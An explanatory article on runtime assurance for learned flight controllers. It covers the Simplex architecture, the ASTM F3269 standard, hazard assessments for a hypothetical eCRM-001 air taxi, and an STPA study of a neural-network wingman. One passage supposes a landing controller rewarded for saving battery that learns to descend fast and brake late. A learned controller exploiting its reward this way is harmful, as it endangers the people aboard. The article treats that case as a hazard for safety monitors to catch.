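# Runtime assurance for learned flight controllers: how performance and safety requirements are allocated to the safety monitor

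## What is runtime assurance, and why would a learned flight controller need it?

Runtime assurance is a way of designing an aircraft system so that a function that nobody can fully verify before flight can still fly the aircraft. While that function is in control, a simpler and thoroughly verified safety monitor keeps checking the aircraft's state. If the aircraft comes too close to an unsafe condition, the monitor triggers a switch to a backup controller that engineers have verified in the ordinary way. The unverified function is often a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on examples, but it can also be an adaptive control law or commercial software whose supplier does not share the source code.

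Approval of flight software depends on evidence that engineers gather during design, and much of that evidence does not exist for a neural network. Runtime assurance addresses this problem.

### How flight software earns approval before take-off

Engineers list the ways each of the aircraft's functions can fail or misbehave. Each of these is a failure condition, such as loss of roll control during landing. They then grade each condition by how it would affect the aircraft, crew and passengers. The grade determines how rare the condition has to be and sets the development assurance level (DAL), a letter from A (most rigorous) to E that specifies how carefully engineers must develop a system that could cause the condition.

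Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020), in *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, a study that NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) paid for, used these grades for a small aircraft with two to six passenger seats:

| Severity | Effect on the aircraft and the people aboard | Highest rate per flight hour | Usual level |
|---|---|---|---|
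| Catastrophic | Normally loss of the aircraft, with multiple deaths | 1 in 10 million | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to an occupant | 1 in 1 million | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew; possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Negligible | No effect on safety; inconvenience at most | No limit | E |

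The severity definitions and rates come from the standards body ASTM International. Peterson's team used the 2017 text; the current version is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Safety Assessment of Systems and Equipment in Small Aircraft* (2026). The letters are the default pairing, but the rules for small aircraft sometimes accept a less rigorous one.

Peterson and colleagues found that the industry's standards prescribe activities for each assurance level without stating what the activities should achieve, so they inferred the aims themselves. On their reading, a level D system may still contain pieces that nobody has verified or linked to a requirement. Level C requires links from the aircraft's requirements down to the lowest level of the required implementation. At level A, every piece must be verified and linked to a requirement.

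For software, DO-178C sets out the work needed to meet these aims. A team writes down what the software must do, refines this into requirements detailed enough to code from, and records which requirement each piece of code serves. It then writes test cases from the requirements, not from the code, and measures which parts of the code the tests exercise, known as structural coverage. At level C the tests must execute every statement, and at level A they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. If no test reaches a piece of code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the program can do something that nobody asked for. The purpose is to demonstrate that software implements its requirements "and nothing else", according to Cofer's slides for the aerospace company Collins, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020).

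### Where a neural network breaks the chain

The code of a neural network is short. It multiplies numbers, adds them up, applies a simple function and repeats. Training sets the weights, which can number in the millions and determine how the network behaves. An engineer can trace the multiplication loop to a requirement, but nobody can do the same for an individual weight. A handful of test images may well execute every line of code, giving 100 per cent coverage while showing almost nothing about what the network will do with the next image.

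Cofer concluded that nothing in the source code of a learned component traces to design intent, and that neither structural coverage nor formal methods (mathematical proof about programs) could yet close the gap. His team illustrated the gap with a network that used camera images to estimate a taxiing aircraft's position relative to the centreline. To provoke unsafe behaviour, they trained it only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. A well-trained version of such a network and a badly trained one can have exactly the same code, so inspecting the code cannot tell them apart.

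Peterson and colleagues made the same argument about any algorithm, learned or not, that adapts to its surroundings in flight, because designers cannot fully know those surroundings in advance. They called such algorithms "non-deterministic", but did not necessarily mean that they were random.

A developer cannot practically test a network for long enough to demonstrate failure rates this low. If failures arrive at a constant rate, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one per 10 million hours takes about 30 million hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than three years. Retraining the network produces a different function, so the failure-free hours must be accumulated again.

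Runtime assurance leaves the network unproven and bases the safety argument on the parts around it. Peterson and colleagues described the aim as a safety case that the whole system is as safe as one fully verified at design time. Each project has to demonstrate this for its own system, because choosing a runtime assurance architecture does not establish it.

### From Simplex to a published standard

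Runtime assurance is older than the interest in neural networks. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the Simplex architecture so that industrial control software could be replaced while the plant was running, without a faulty new version making the plant unstable. In a version that Danbing Seto described, three controllers share one processor: an experimental one with new features, a baseline one that engineers have tested extensively, and a safety controller that performs modestly but works in a very wide range of conditions. If the experimental controller brings the plant to the edge of the range that the safety controller can handle, the safety controller takes over and steers the plant back to where the baseline controller works. The baseline controller then takes over.

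Sha summarized the principle as using simplicity to control complexity, according to the history of the field that Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues give in *ASTM F3269*. They trace the use of the name "run time assurance" for this family of designs to a 2013 study by Clark and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

The Virginia firm Barron Associates brought the approach to aircraft. In a three-year programme for the Air Force laboratory, it surrounded an uncertified advanced controller with certified parts and treated the assembly as a fully certified system. The programme then stacked these assemblies, from the control loops that steady the aircraft up to mission planning for a whole fleet. In a stack, unlike in a single controller, a loss of performance at one level can become a safety problem at the next. For example, a backup at a lower level may respond more slowly than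 the controller it replaces, and the guidance level above may then be unable to keep the aircraft clear of others.

Two of the 2020 NASA report's four authors worked at Barron Associates, so its largely favourable view of the method comes in part from people who developed it.

NASA was interested in runtime assurance for general aviation and drones. In 2016, Hook and colleagues proposed that owners of small aircraft could install cheap off-the-shelf autopilots if a monitor supervised the autopilots. In the related designs that Peterson and colleagues reviewed, the human pilot was the backup. A later project at NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center divided flying into separate functions and gave each its own monitor, which raised the question of how to arbitrate when two monitors call for different actions.

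Standardisation followed with ASTM's F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), which covered unmanned aircraft only. The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), was still written mainly for drones, but it allowed that the method may also suit aspects of crewed aircraft and ground systems. Nagarajan and colleagues, who took part in the revision, list among its goals more guidance on designing monitors and requirements that leave developers free to choose their own implementation.

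No third edition has appeared. ASTM lists the 2021 text as active, and a contents list for the 2026 volume of its standards still includes it. People disagree about how much freedom the text gives a developer who wants to fly a learned controller.

### The parts and what passes between them

ASTM divides the protected function into five parts. One is the learned controller, which ASTM calls the complex function. Developers must build the other four to the level of assurance the safety assessment requires.

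Input checking comes first, because a monitor that works from bad data is useless. One check rejects impossible values. A compass heading may arrive as a 32-bit whole number, which can run into the billions, although only values from 0 to 360 make sense. Another check compares independent measurements with a known model of how they should move together. For example, if the altimeter shows a climb while the vertical-speed sensor shows a descent, at least one of them is wrong. Peterson and colleagues skipped this step by assuming that all data entering the protected function is already trustworthy. That simplifies the diagram, but someone still has to ensure that the data is trustworthy.

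The safety monitor and the backup controller receive checked data and may use nothing else. The learned controller can also use unverified sources, such as raw camera images. Both controllers send their commands to the switch, and the backup controller must have an output ready when the monitor selects it. The monitor selects exactly one controller at any time. The switch accepts that selection only from the monitor and passes the selected controller's commands to the aircraft.

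What should the monitor look at? Cofer distinguished four possibilities:

- the inputs to the learned controller, to catch conditions in which it is known to do badly;
- its internal activity, to catch patterns that go with low confidence;
- its outputs, to catch commands outside fixed limits;
- the aircraft itself, to catch an approaching violation of a safety rule, such as leaving the runway.

A monitor that watches the aircraft can work without any information about the learned controller's internals. However, it can detect a problem only after the aircraft has started to go wrong, which leaves less time to respond.

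Cofer also questioned whether engineers can define a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the learned controller, as runtime assurance requires. They plausibly can for taxiing, because a satellite position and a runway map are enough to check whether the aircraft is drifting off the runway. This is much harder for a network that has to recognise a person on a landing pad. A monitor that could detect when the network had missed someone would have to solve the same recognition problem, and would then need a monitor of its own. Runtime assurance works best where the safe limits are simple to state and measure, even if flying well within them is complicated.

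Much of the literature uses "runtime monitoring" and "runtime assurance" interchangeably, but Brat and Pai (2023) distinguish them in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of preliminary recommendations from NASA. Monitoring means observing a system as it runs, and assurance adds a response that the monitor triggers. An engine recorder that logs vibration for the maintenance crew only monitors. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on US military jets is runtime assurance because it takes control from a pilot about to hit the ground. Brat and Pai count a warning alarm as a response, while ASTM requires a recovery function that takes over the output. ASTM's narrower definition is the useful one for a learned controller, because an alarm protects the aircraft only if somebody reacts in time.

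ASTM advises designers not to use runtime assurance to compensate for a poorly designed learned controller. A controller that keeps reaching its limits will repeatedly be replaced by the backup, and each switch carries risks, such as a sudden jolt in the commands or rapid switching back and forth between the two controllers.

### One landing, with and without an intervention

The eCRM-001 is a hypothetical aircraft that Peterson and colleagues derived from a reference design by Uber Elevate, Uber's air-taxi arm, to work through a certification problem in detail. It carries one pilot and four passengers on flights of about half an hour, in daylight and good visibility. It weighs 5,130 pounds (2,327 kg) at take-off, cruises at 130 knots and has a range of 60 miles. Rotors at the wingtips tilt upwards for vertical flight and forwards for cruise. Other lifting rotors on the wings and fuselage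 help during take-off and landing, then fold away.

The aircraft has too many rotors and surfaces for a pilot to control each one directly, so its controls are layered. The lowest layer turns a desired roll or pitch angle into rotor commands. In the layer above, the pilot chooses a horizontal speed and direction, and the controller calculates the angles. The top layer is an automatic landing function, included for economic reasons. Hovering drains the batteries, so a quick, efficient descent leaves energy for more flights between charges.

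The landing function plans a path to the landing site around any obstacles. It first computes the smoothest path ignoring them. It then adds the obstacles in simplified form, recomputes the path, and repeats until the path meets all the constraints and hardly changes between rounds. It uses the result to produce a stream of speed commands for the layers below.

This planner contains no neural network. It stands in for the learned controller because Peterson's team expected it to be very expensive to verify, and so developed it to a low level of confidence. The lack of a neural network matters less for the monitor's logic than for perception, because the safety analysis has to assume the worst behaviour the low-confidence function is capable of, whatever is inside it. The study did not cover certification of the sensors that detect obstacles, or of their software, and a real air taxi is likely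 to use a neural network there.

A second path through the two lower layers stands by, with a constant neutral command as its input. The aircraft would receive the same command from a pilot who had let go of the stick, and it responds by stopping and hovering in place. Peterson's team called this backup the "primary" system, although it does not fly the landing in normal operation. In certification, "primary" refers to the system that meets the safety requirements. FAA guidance uses the word the same way for brakes. If an aircraft uses electronic brakes most of the time but only its mechanical brakes comply with all the rules, the mechanical brakes count as primary.

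During an uneventful moment in a landing, the sensors report the aircraft's position, speed and attitude. From these, the landing function computes its next speed command, such as to continue down and slightly left, and the backup path computes a command to hover. Meanwhile, the monitor compares the aircraft's state with its limits, finds enough margin and selects the landing function. The switch passes that command on, the rotors respond, the aircraft moves a little, and the sensors measure the new state to start the next cycle.

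Suppose that some cycles later an error in the planner steers the aircraft towards a wall beside the landing site. The first steps of the cycle run as before, and the landing function produces a command that looks no different from the others. But this time the monitor finds that the aircraft has crossed the threshold for intervention, so it selects the backup, and the landing function's commands no longer reach the rotors. The threshold lies inside the limit the aircraft must never cross, because a moving aircraft needs time and space to stop. Peterson's team derived the threshold from three nested regions of safe states.

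ASTM distinguishes three possible outcomes once the backup takes over. The aircraft may return to normal conditions, and the monitor may then give control back to the original function. The aircraft may stay safely under the backup for the rest of the operation. Or the backup may fail to keep it within the outer limit, in which case the protected function as a whole has failed. On the eCRM-001, the plan is for the backup to bring the aircraft to a hover and for the pilot to then complete the landing by hand.

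## How does a functional hazard assessment decide what the monitor must prevent?

The monitor on the eCRM-001 intervenes when the aircraft comes too close to a limit, so engineers must first decide which limits to give it. They do this with a functional hazard assessment (FHA), which produces a list of failure conditions graded by severity. They start the FHA before anyone has chosen the hardware or written the software, so the list describes effects on the aircraft and the people aboard and leaves the causes for later analysis. This suits a learned controller, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong inside it.

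Peterson and colleagues followed ARP4761, the aviation industry's guidelines for safety assessment. They published extracts from two assessments, one for the whole aircraft and one for its flight and propulsion controls.

### From functions to failure conditions

Analysts begin by listing everything the aircraft must do. For the eCRM-001, the top level has four entries: structural integrity, control of movement, power, and a group covering loading, maintenance and occupants' needs. Control of movement divides into vertical flight, forward flight, movement on the ground and the pilot's situational awareness. Vertical flight divides into lift, yaw (turning the nose left or right), roll and pitch. Peterson's team developed only the vertical-flight branch, with lift in the most detail.

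For each function, the analysts consider a total loss, a partial loss and a malfunction, in which the function still operates but incorrectly. Lift malfunctions when the aircraft produces lift that nobody commanded, or more or less lift than commanded.

The eCRM-001 has six lifting units: a rotor at each wingtip, a stack of rotors on each wing, and a stack at each end of the fuselage. The team assumed that any five of them provide enough lift in the worst expected conditions. Total loss of lift control therefore means that fewer than five work, although most of the rotors may still be turning.

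The analysts then describe the effects of each condition in each phase of flight. An average eCRM-001 flight lasts 1,734 seconds. Vertical flight and the transitions to and from it take 204 seconds, and the final descent from the hover takes 40. In cruise, the wing and tail supply the necessary lift, so a rotor failure that would be fatal over the landing pad may be much less serious.

For each phase, the assessment covers the aircraft, the crew and the other occupants separately. The worst of these effects sets the severity, and with it the permitted rate. For lift during take-off and landing, Peterson and colleagues reached these results:

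| Failure condition | Worst effect | Severity | Highest rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of minimum lift control | The aircraft cannot hold its path and hits the ground or its surroundings; deaths | Catastrophic | 1 in 10 million |
| Uncommanded lift | Unpredictable climb or descent, possibly ending in a fatal impact | Catastrophic | 1 in 10 million |
| Diminished lift | Significantly more work for the pilot | Major | 1 in 100,000 |
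| Excessive lift | Slightly more work for the pilot | Minor | 1 in 1,000 |

For a flight this short, one event in 10 million flight hours is about one in 21 million flights. The limit for a large airliner is a hundred times stricter.

Loss of roll or pitch control is also catastrophic. Loss of yaw control is hazardous, one grade lower, because the team expected it to injure or kill some passengers but not destroy the aircraft. The team also listed partial loss of lift but published no grade for it.

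These grades are judgements, and the one for excessive lift is open to question. It is minor because the pilot notices the extra climb and corrects it, but the pilot is not flying during an automatic landing. Peterson's team gave as one reason for having a monitor, elsewhere in the same study, that some hazards develop too fast for a pilot to notice them in time. Excessive lift could be much worse than minor if nobody corrects the climb or if there is something overhead. An assessment written for a hand-flown aircraft needs to be reviewed before anyone uses it for an automatic function.

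### The same error at a single rotor

The aircraft-level assessment treats lift as one quantity. The second assessment goes down a level and considers each type of lifting unit separately:

| Failure condition in one unit | Wingtip rotor | Wing rotor stack | Fuselage rotor stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of all its lift | Major | Major | Major |
| Loss of half its lift | Minor | Minor | Minor |
| Uncommanded lift, single rotor | Major | Major | Minor |
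| Uncommanded lift, two rotors | Hazardous | Major | Major |
| Too much lift | Hazardous | Minor | Minor |
| Too little lift | Hazardous | Minor | Minor |

Losing a whole unit is only major, because the other five can still land the aircraft. It does use up the entire safety margin.

Excessive lift is minor across the whole aircraft but hazardous at one wingtip. If all the rotors produce slightly too much lift, the aircraft climbs a little faster than intended, but if only one wingtip rotor does, the aircraft rolls. A monitor that checked only vertical speed would detect the faster climb but could miss the roll.

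The grades are again debatable. The team graded too much lift at a wingtip as hazardous, but the worksheet describes a slight roll that the pilot can control and some passenger discomfort, which hardly match the definition of that grade. The team also recorded that the aircraft would be unstable along its path, and presumably based the grade on that.

Whether the monitor has to cover these rotor-level conditions depends on where the designers draw the boundary of the untrusted software. If the landing function produces only speed commands and trusted layers turn them into rotor commands, a planning error cannot affect one wingtip alone. But Peterson and colleagues also allowed a design in which the untrusted software includes its own copy of those lower layers. In that design, the untrusted software commands the rotors directly and could cause any condition in the table.

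### From failure conditions to requirements

Peterson's team gave the monitor the general task of watching for every hazard associated with the landing function and switching to the backup if one appears imminent.

The type of failure determines which part receives the requirement. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) compares the standard ways of arranging trusted and untrusted parts in an aircraft. A monitor placed beside a complex function mainly protects against wrong output, while a backup mainly protects against no output. Runtime assurance combines a monitor with a backup.

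Uncommanded lift is a malfunction, so the monitor has something to detect. The row might become this requirement: while the landing function is in control, the monitor shall detect any climb or descent that threatens to take the aircraft out of the safe region, and shall select the backup while recovery is still possible. The safe region is the set of states, with margins, that the aircraft must never leave. The protected function as a whole may fail to meet this requirement at most once in 10 million flight hours. A separate calculation divides that allowance among the parts.

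Loss of minimum lift control is less straightforward, because its causes call for different protection:

- **The landing function stops producing commands.** This is easy to detect. The backup must have a command ready at all times, and whatever silenced the landing function must not silence the backup as well. These are availability requirements.
- **Two lifting units stop.** The backup uses the same rotors, so switching to it restores nothing. The requirement falls on the motors, the batteries and the rotors themselves.
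- **The landing function commands a descent that destroys lift.** A rotor that sinks too quickly into its own downwash can enter vortex ring state, in which air recirculates around the blades and extra power yields little extra lift. Every component works, yet the aircraft falls. The monitor can guard against this by watching the speed and direction of the descent, and Peterson and colleagues included vortex ring state when they derived its limits.

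Diminished and excessive lift lead to weaker requirements. A monitor that tracks the aircraft's path will respond to diminished lift once the path becomes dangerous, and can leave a slightly slow climb to the pilot. Responding to every small deviation would add interventions without preventing many accidents.

None of these rows covers the planning error that steers the aircraft towards a wall, because the lift may be exactly as commanded throughout. The published list of aircraft functions has no entry for keeping clear of obstacles, which is the pilot's job on a hand-flown aircraft. The landing function takes over that job, so avoiding obstacles becomes an aircraft function and needs its own failure conditions. Peterson's team gave the monitor a limit based on distance and speed relative to an obstacle, but the lift assessment alone would not have produced it. When a learned controller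 takes over a task a person used to do, the analysts have to add that task to the list before they can assess it.

### Repeating the assessment with the monitor installed

A monitor that can take control of an aircraft can do so at the wrong moment, so the engineers have to assess the system again with the monitor, the switch and the backup included.

The worksheets that Peterson and colleagues published have no rows for the monitor, but the team listed questions that an analysis of the monitor must answer. Is the monitor's output always correct? Does the switch always follow it? Can switching controllers endanger the flight? Can the monitor disturb other critical systems, for example by taking up processor time or by leaving two programs waiting for each other indefinitely?

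Guidewords are one way to turn these questions into failure conditions. Fenn and colleagues describe a set from a method called Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD). The analyst takes each message that passes between two parts and considers what would happen if it never came (omission), came when nobody needed it (commission), came early, came late, or had the wrong content (value). The monitor's main message is its choice of controller. In the eCRM-001's landing, the guidewords give these cases:

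| Guideword | The monitor's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | It never selects the backup | Missed intervention: the aircraft continues towards the wall |
| Commission | It selects the backup although the landing is safe | Needless intervention: the aircraft stops and hovers, and the pilot has to land it |
| Early | It selects the backup well before the threshold | The aircraft hovers further from the pad than necessary, which drains the batteries |
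| Late | It selects the backup once recovery is no longer possible | The backup brakes, but the aircraft hits the wall |
| Value | It selects the wrong controller, for example by returning control too soon | The landing function resumes its flight towards the wall |

A missed or late intervention is as severe as the hazard it should have prevented, which here is catastrophic. A missed intervention does no harm if the landing function is behaving well at the time, but the analysis has to assume the landing function's worst behavior.

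The severity of a needless intervention depends on the circumstances. With a trained pilot, a healthy battery and clear air, it is probably minor, causing some extra work and a delay. It is worse if the battery is nearly empty or the pilot does not realise that the automatic landing has ended. A badly tuned monitor can cause a needless intervention on any flight, even when the landing function is working correctly.

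A safety assessment can easily confuse a monitor that misses an intervention with one that has stopped running. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, found this kind of mistake in an earlier assessment of a different system, which uses a neural network to recognise "No Entry" signs and warn the crew of a taxiing aircraft. That assessment treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function. But a warning can also be missing while every part is switched on and working, because the network did not recognise the sign. This is a malfunction, and it needs different protection, because a regular signal confirming that a monitor is running will reveal one that has stopped but not one that is running and has misjudged the situation.

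The assessment must also cover failures of the switch. If it sticks on the backup, the aircraft loses its automatic landing function and the pilot lands by hand. If it sticks on the landing function, the fault goes unnoticed until the monitor commands a switch to the backup and nothing happens. If the safety argument does not rely on the landing function behaving correctly, this second fault is a single failure that can lead to catastrophe, which the ASTM rules that Peterson's team applied do not allow. The designers then need a second way to disconnect the landing function, or at least a test that exposes the fault before flight.

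Switching controllers can also be dangerous when both work properly. The landing function may be commanding a brisk descent to the left when the backup commands a stop. Changing between these commands within a single cycle can make the aircraft pitch or roll sharply close to the ground. The analysis has to cover this transient as well as the time the monitor takes to detect the problem and switch.

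Fenn and colleagues also noted that some of the monitor's safety requirements can come from the development of the learned controller, where the engineers may have worked with less rigour. Suppose the developers find that a network performs poorly in low light and decide that the backup should take over there. The light level at which the monitor switches to the backup is now a safety requirement on a highly trusted monitor, so somebody has to check it again to the monitor's standard.

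### What an analysis of the control loops adds

Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, starts from the whole set of control loops, including the people in them, whereas analysts apply guidewords to one message at a time. STPA treats an accident as the result of inadequate control, whether or not any component has broken. Analysts define the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that lead to them, then draw a diagram showing who controls what and what information comes back. Next, they look for unsafe control actions, which are cases where a controller creates danger by giving a command in the wrong situation, not giving it, timing it badly or keeping it up for the wrong length of time. For each one, they work out how it might happen and write a requirement to prevent it.

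*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) was the first to apply STPA to a neural network controller with runtime assurance. It analyzes a hypothetical flight test called "Have Leash", in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a human-piloted lead aircraft. The wingman is either the X-62 VISTA (a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft) or a Learjet with similar equipment. It carries a safety pilot who can take control at any time.

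The wingman has three layers of protection. A runtime assurance module keeps it away from the lead aircraft and inside the permitted airspace. A separate envelope monitor checks quantities such as speed, roll and angle of attack, and hands control to the safety pilot if one of them exceeds its limit. The safety pilot watches everything else.

Unlike the switch on the eCRM-001, the runtime assurance module finds the command nearest to the network's that satisfies the safety constraints, meaning the one with the smallest squared distance from the original. If the network's command is already safe, the module passes it on unchanged. A needless intervention may then be a small correction instead of a full stop. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) covers the later use of control barrier functions, the technique behind this design, on the VISTA itself.

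Hobbs and colleagues listed six hazards. Four concern safety: coming too close to another aircraft or the terrain, losing control, leaving the permitted airspace, and manoeuvring violently enough to harm the pilot or the aircraft. The other two, losing test data and failing to carry out the planned test, would waste the flight. The team then worked through the signals between the parts. These are some of the unsafe control actions they found:

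| Part | Unsafe control action | How it could happen | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Commands a manoeuvre that breaks the safe distance | Its training ignored the safety constraints | Penalise such manoeuvres in training, or train with runtime assurance active |
| Runtime assurance module | Sends an unsafe command | It gives speed in feet per second where the next part expects knots | Use the same units and format |
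| Runtime assurance module | Sends no safe command | The crew turned it off and on again with the aircraft already too close | Check the distance and warn the crew before reactivation |
| Runtime assurance module | Corrects the command too late | The calculation overruns its time slot | Finish within part of the slot |
| Envelope monitor | Hands over to the pilot with the aircraft inside its limits | Sensor noise close to a limit | Keep the aircraft inside the limits even with noise |
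| Safety pilot | Takes over too early | The pilot does not know the automatic limits well | Explain the limits before every test |

A functional hazard assessment would probably have found the late correction, but could easily have missed the case in which the crew turns the module off and on again. In that case, the module works as designed, but the crew activates it when it may have no safe command to issue. The analysis led the team to require a similar check at the start of each test, to confirm that the aircraft is far enough from the lead and the airspace boundary for the module to protect it.

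The analysis also showed that the crew lacked information, so the team added signals to show what the network is doing and whether the control selector, which passes either the pilot's or the automatic command to the aircraft, has stopped receiving commands. Errors in these signals can be dangerous. If the envelope monitor has handed control to the pilot but its display shows otherwise, the pilot may not know that nobody is flying. The eCRM-001 could have the same problem when its backup stops the aircraft and leaves the landing to the pilot. The system must therefore be required both to switch and to tell the pilot that it has switched.

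The layers can also interfere with each other. A sharp turn that avoids a collision may exceed one of the envelope monitor's limits, in which case that monitor ends the test. Hobbs and colleagues required the runtime assurance module to stay within those limits but did not specify how much margin it would need.

STPA does not produce the permitted rates that make the functional assessment useful to a designer. For example, the study requires the runtime assurance module to activate only when necessary, but no test can confirm this until someone sets an acceptable error rate. The team, which described its requirements as early work, recommended setting rates for missed detections and false alarms during design but proposed no figures. A project could use STPA to identify scenarios and the functional assessment to set the severity and permitted rate of each outcome.

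### Can a controller be unsafe without failing?

The neural network's entry in the STPA table suggests an objection to functional hazard assessments, which list failures. A learned controller can be dangerous while doing exactly what it was trained to do. For example, a landing controller rewarded in training for saving battery power may learn to descend fast and brake at the last moment. An analyst who looked only for broken parts would miss this hazard, because no component has broken and the software runs as written.

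Pai explains that aviation safety engineers use "failure" to cover malfunction as well as loss of function, and that the causes can include mistakes in the requirements and unintended interactions between systems that each work correctly. Rewarding the wrong behaviour is a mistake in the requirements. The functional assessment grades the fast descent by its effect on the aircraft, whether a broken sensor or a badly chosen reward caused it.

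Pai also showed how to give such behaviour a probability. A network that no longer learns in service always gives the same answer to the same input, so it does not fail at random as a motor might. If it misreads a particular scene, it will misread that scene every time. But the scenes themselves arrive with some frequency. The probability of failure is the combined probability of all the inputs that the network gets wrong:

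P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of meeting input x, and 1(x) is 1 if the network's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Pai entered this probability in a fault tree, a diagram that shows how individual failures combine into a larger one. Engineers normally leave software errors out of the numerical part of such trees. The method requires knowing how often each kind of input will occur, which is difficult for an aircraft that lands in many places.

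The reply works only if the failure conditions are worded broadly enough, and those for the eCRM-001 may not be. Peterson and colleagues defined "uncommanded" as activation without a command from the pilot, or through an equipment fault. The pilot commands none of the lift during an automatic landing, so a literal reading makes the whole landing uncommanded. If the landing function's commands count as commands, the catastrophic row doesn't cover the reckless descent. A better definition would refer to the result, such as vertical motion that threatens to take the aircraft out of the safe region, which the monitor can measure without knowing what anyone intended.

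A stronger version of the objection concerns dangers that nobody listed. "Have Leash" nearly provides an example. The jet wash behind the lead aircraft is turbulent enough to make the wingman lose control if it stays there, but the runtime assurance module has no information about this turbulence. The network could keep its distance from the lead, remain inside the permitted airspace and still settle in the jet wash without the module intervening. Hobbs and colleagues could discourage this behaviour in training and ask the safety pilot to watch for it only because they had identified the danger.

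Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) also warn in *RL-STPA* that software that overrides unsafe actions works for known hazards but struggles with behaviour its designers did not anticipate. They adapted STPA to search for such behaviour in controllers trained by reinforcement learning. A network has no internal parts that can be examined one by one, so they divide the mission into phases and test the trained controller in each. Their example is a small drone that delivers packages in a forest, with separate tests for navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing. The method calls for adding sensor noise, delays and wind of up to 40 miles per hour, and recording where the controller becomes unsafe. The results guide further training and provide operating limits for a runtime monitor.

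This can add hazards that no analyst would have thought of, but it cannot show that the hazard list is complete, and Senczyszyn's team do not claim a formal guarantee. People still choose which conditions to vary and how far, so a controller that becomes dangerous only in a 50-mile-per-hour wind would pass all of these tests.

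## Which requirements go to the learned controller, and which to the monitor, switch and backup?

The learned controller is assigned the performance requirements, such as accuracy, efficiency and comfort. The monitor, switch and backup are assigned the safety requirements from the hazard assessment. On the eCRM-001, the learned landing function must reach the pad smoothly without wasting battery power, while the trusted monitor, switch and backup must keep the aircraft inside the safe region whatever the landing function commands.

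According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the runtime layer only restricts what the learned controller may do. Engineers should therefore be able to retrain or replace the controller without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a draft paper, calls this property "separation" and argues that a widely used certification pattern does not provide it. Separation fails, for example, if the safety argument relies on how rarely one version of the controller makes mistakes, because the next version may make more.

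Some requirements apply to both the learned controller and the monitor. Peterson and colleagues expected the landing function to keep clear of obstacles and avoid vortex ring state, and the monitor also guards against both. The landing function needs these requirements because it would trigger the backup on many approaches if it ignored walls. If it fails to meet them, it performs poorly, but the aircraft should still be safe as long as the monitor, switch and backup work.

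### Which controller is normally in charge?

Peterson's team listed questions for designers to answer before dividing the requirements. One is whether the less trusted controller is worth including, since it requires a monitor, a switch and a second controller. For the eCRM-001, the benefit is a shorter hover and more flights per charge. How much the arrangement adds to the design depends on how much of the backup the aircraft would have needed anyway.

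The backup holds the aircraft still by using the control layer that turns a desired speed into roll and pitch angles. Peterson and colleagues knew of no certified commercial aircraft that used this kind of control, but they assumed that the eCRM-001 would already have it for the pilot's use. A developer who needed it only as a backup would have to certify this unfamiliar controller to avoid certifying the learned one.

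The team also described a design in which this speed layer is the less trusted controller and simpler attitude control is the backup. The same function can therefore belong to either the more trusted or the less trusted part of the system, depending on how rigorously engineers develop it.

Another question is which controller flies the aircraft in normal conditions. Peterson's team distinguished two arrangements:

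| | Secondary as main | Primary as main |
|---|---|---|
| Normally in charge | The less trusted controller | The trusted controller |
| Takes over | The trusted controller | The less trusted controller |
| Typical purpose | Better performance, with a safe fallback | A last resort after severe damage |

The eCRM-001 uses the "secondary as main" arrangement, which is the more common one in the literature. Its backup is "primary" in the certification sense, like the mechanical brakes in the FAA's example. A backup that flies for only a few seconds a year still has to meet all the safety requirements, because the aircraft is already in danger when the backup takes over.

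Other designs could use the same arrangement. An operator could send new control software to its fleet and keep the original certified version as the backup. A developer could also pair two controllers that adjust their settings to suit flight conditions. The main controller would have many finely tuned settings, with too many transitions between them to analyse affordably, and the backup would have only a few.

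In the "primary as main" arrangement, the certified controller flies the aircraft until damage leaves it in a state the controller cannot handle. An adaptive controller then tries to save the aircraft. Peterson and colleagues suggested that the adaptive controller might qualify as safety equipment that the rules do not require.

In this arrangement, a missed intervention leaves the aircraft no worse off than it would be without the adaptive controller, but a needless one takes a healthy aircraft away from its trusted controller. This monitor should therefore intervene much less readily than the eCRM-001's. ASTM's 2021 standard does not fit this arrangement because it requires a trusted recovery function.

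### Conditions, measurements and credit

Designers must also decide which conditions should trigger a takeover and how the monitor can detect them in advance. In the worked example, Peterson's team reduced the aircraft's state to three quantities: forward speed, vertical speed and distance from the nearest vertical surface. The monitor has to calculate from these where the aircraft could go next, because it must act while recovery is still possible.

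The monitor can use these quantities only if trusted sensors measure them. The study's flight control computers receive airspeed, altitude, attitude, heading, rotation rates and angle of attack, but not the distance to a wall. The monitor cannot rely on the landing function's obstacle sensors, because the study did not certify them. Its obstacle limit therefore requires adding a trusted distance sensor to the design. A radar or laser rangefinder might meet this requirement. If only a neural network can find the wall in a camera image, the monitor would depend on the kind of function it is supposed to guard against.

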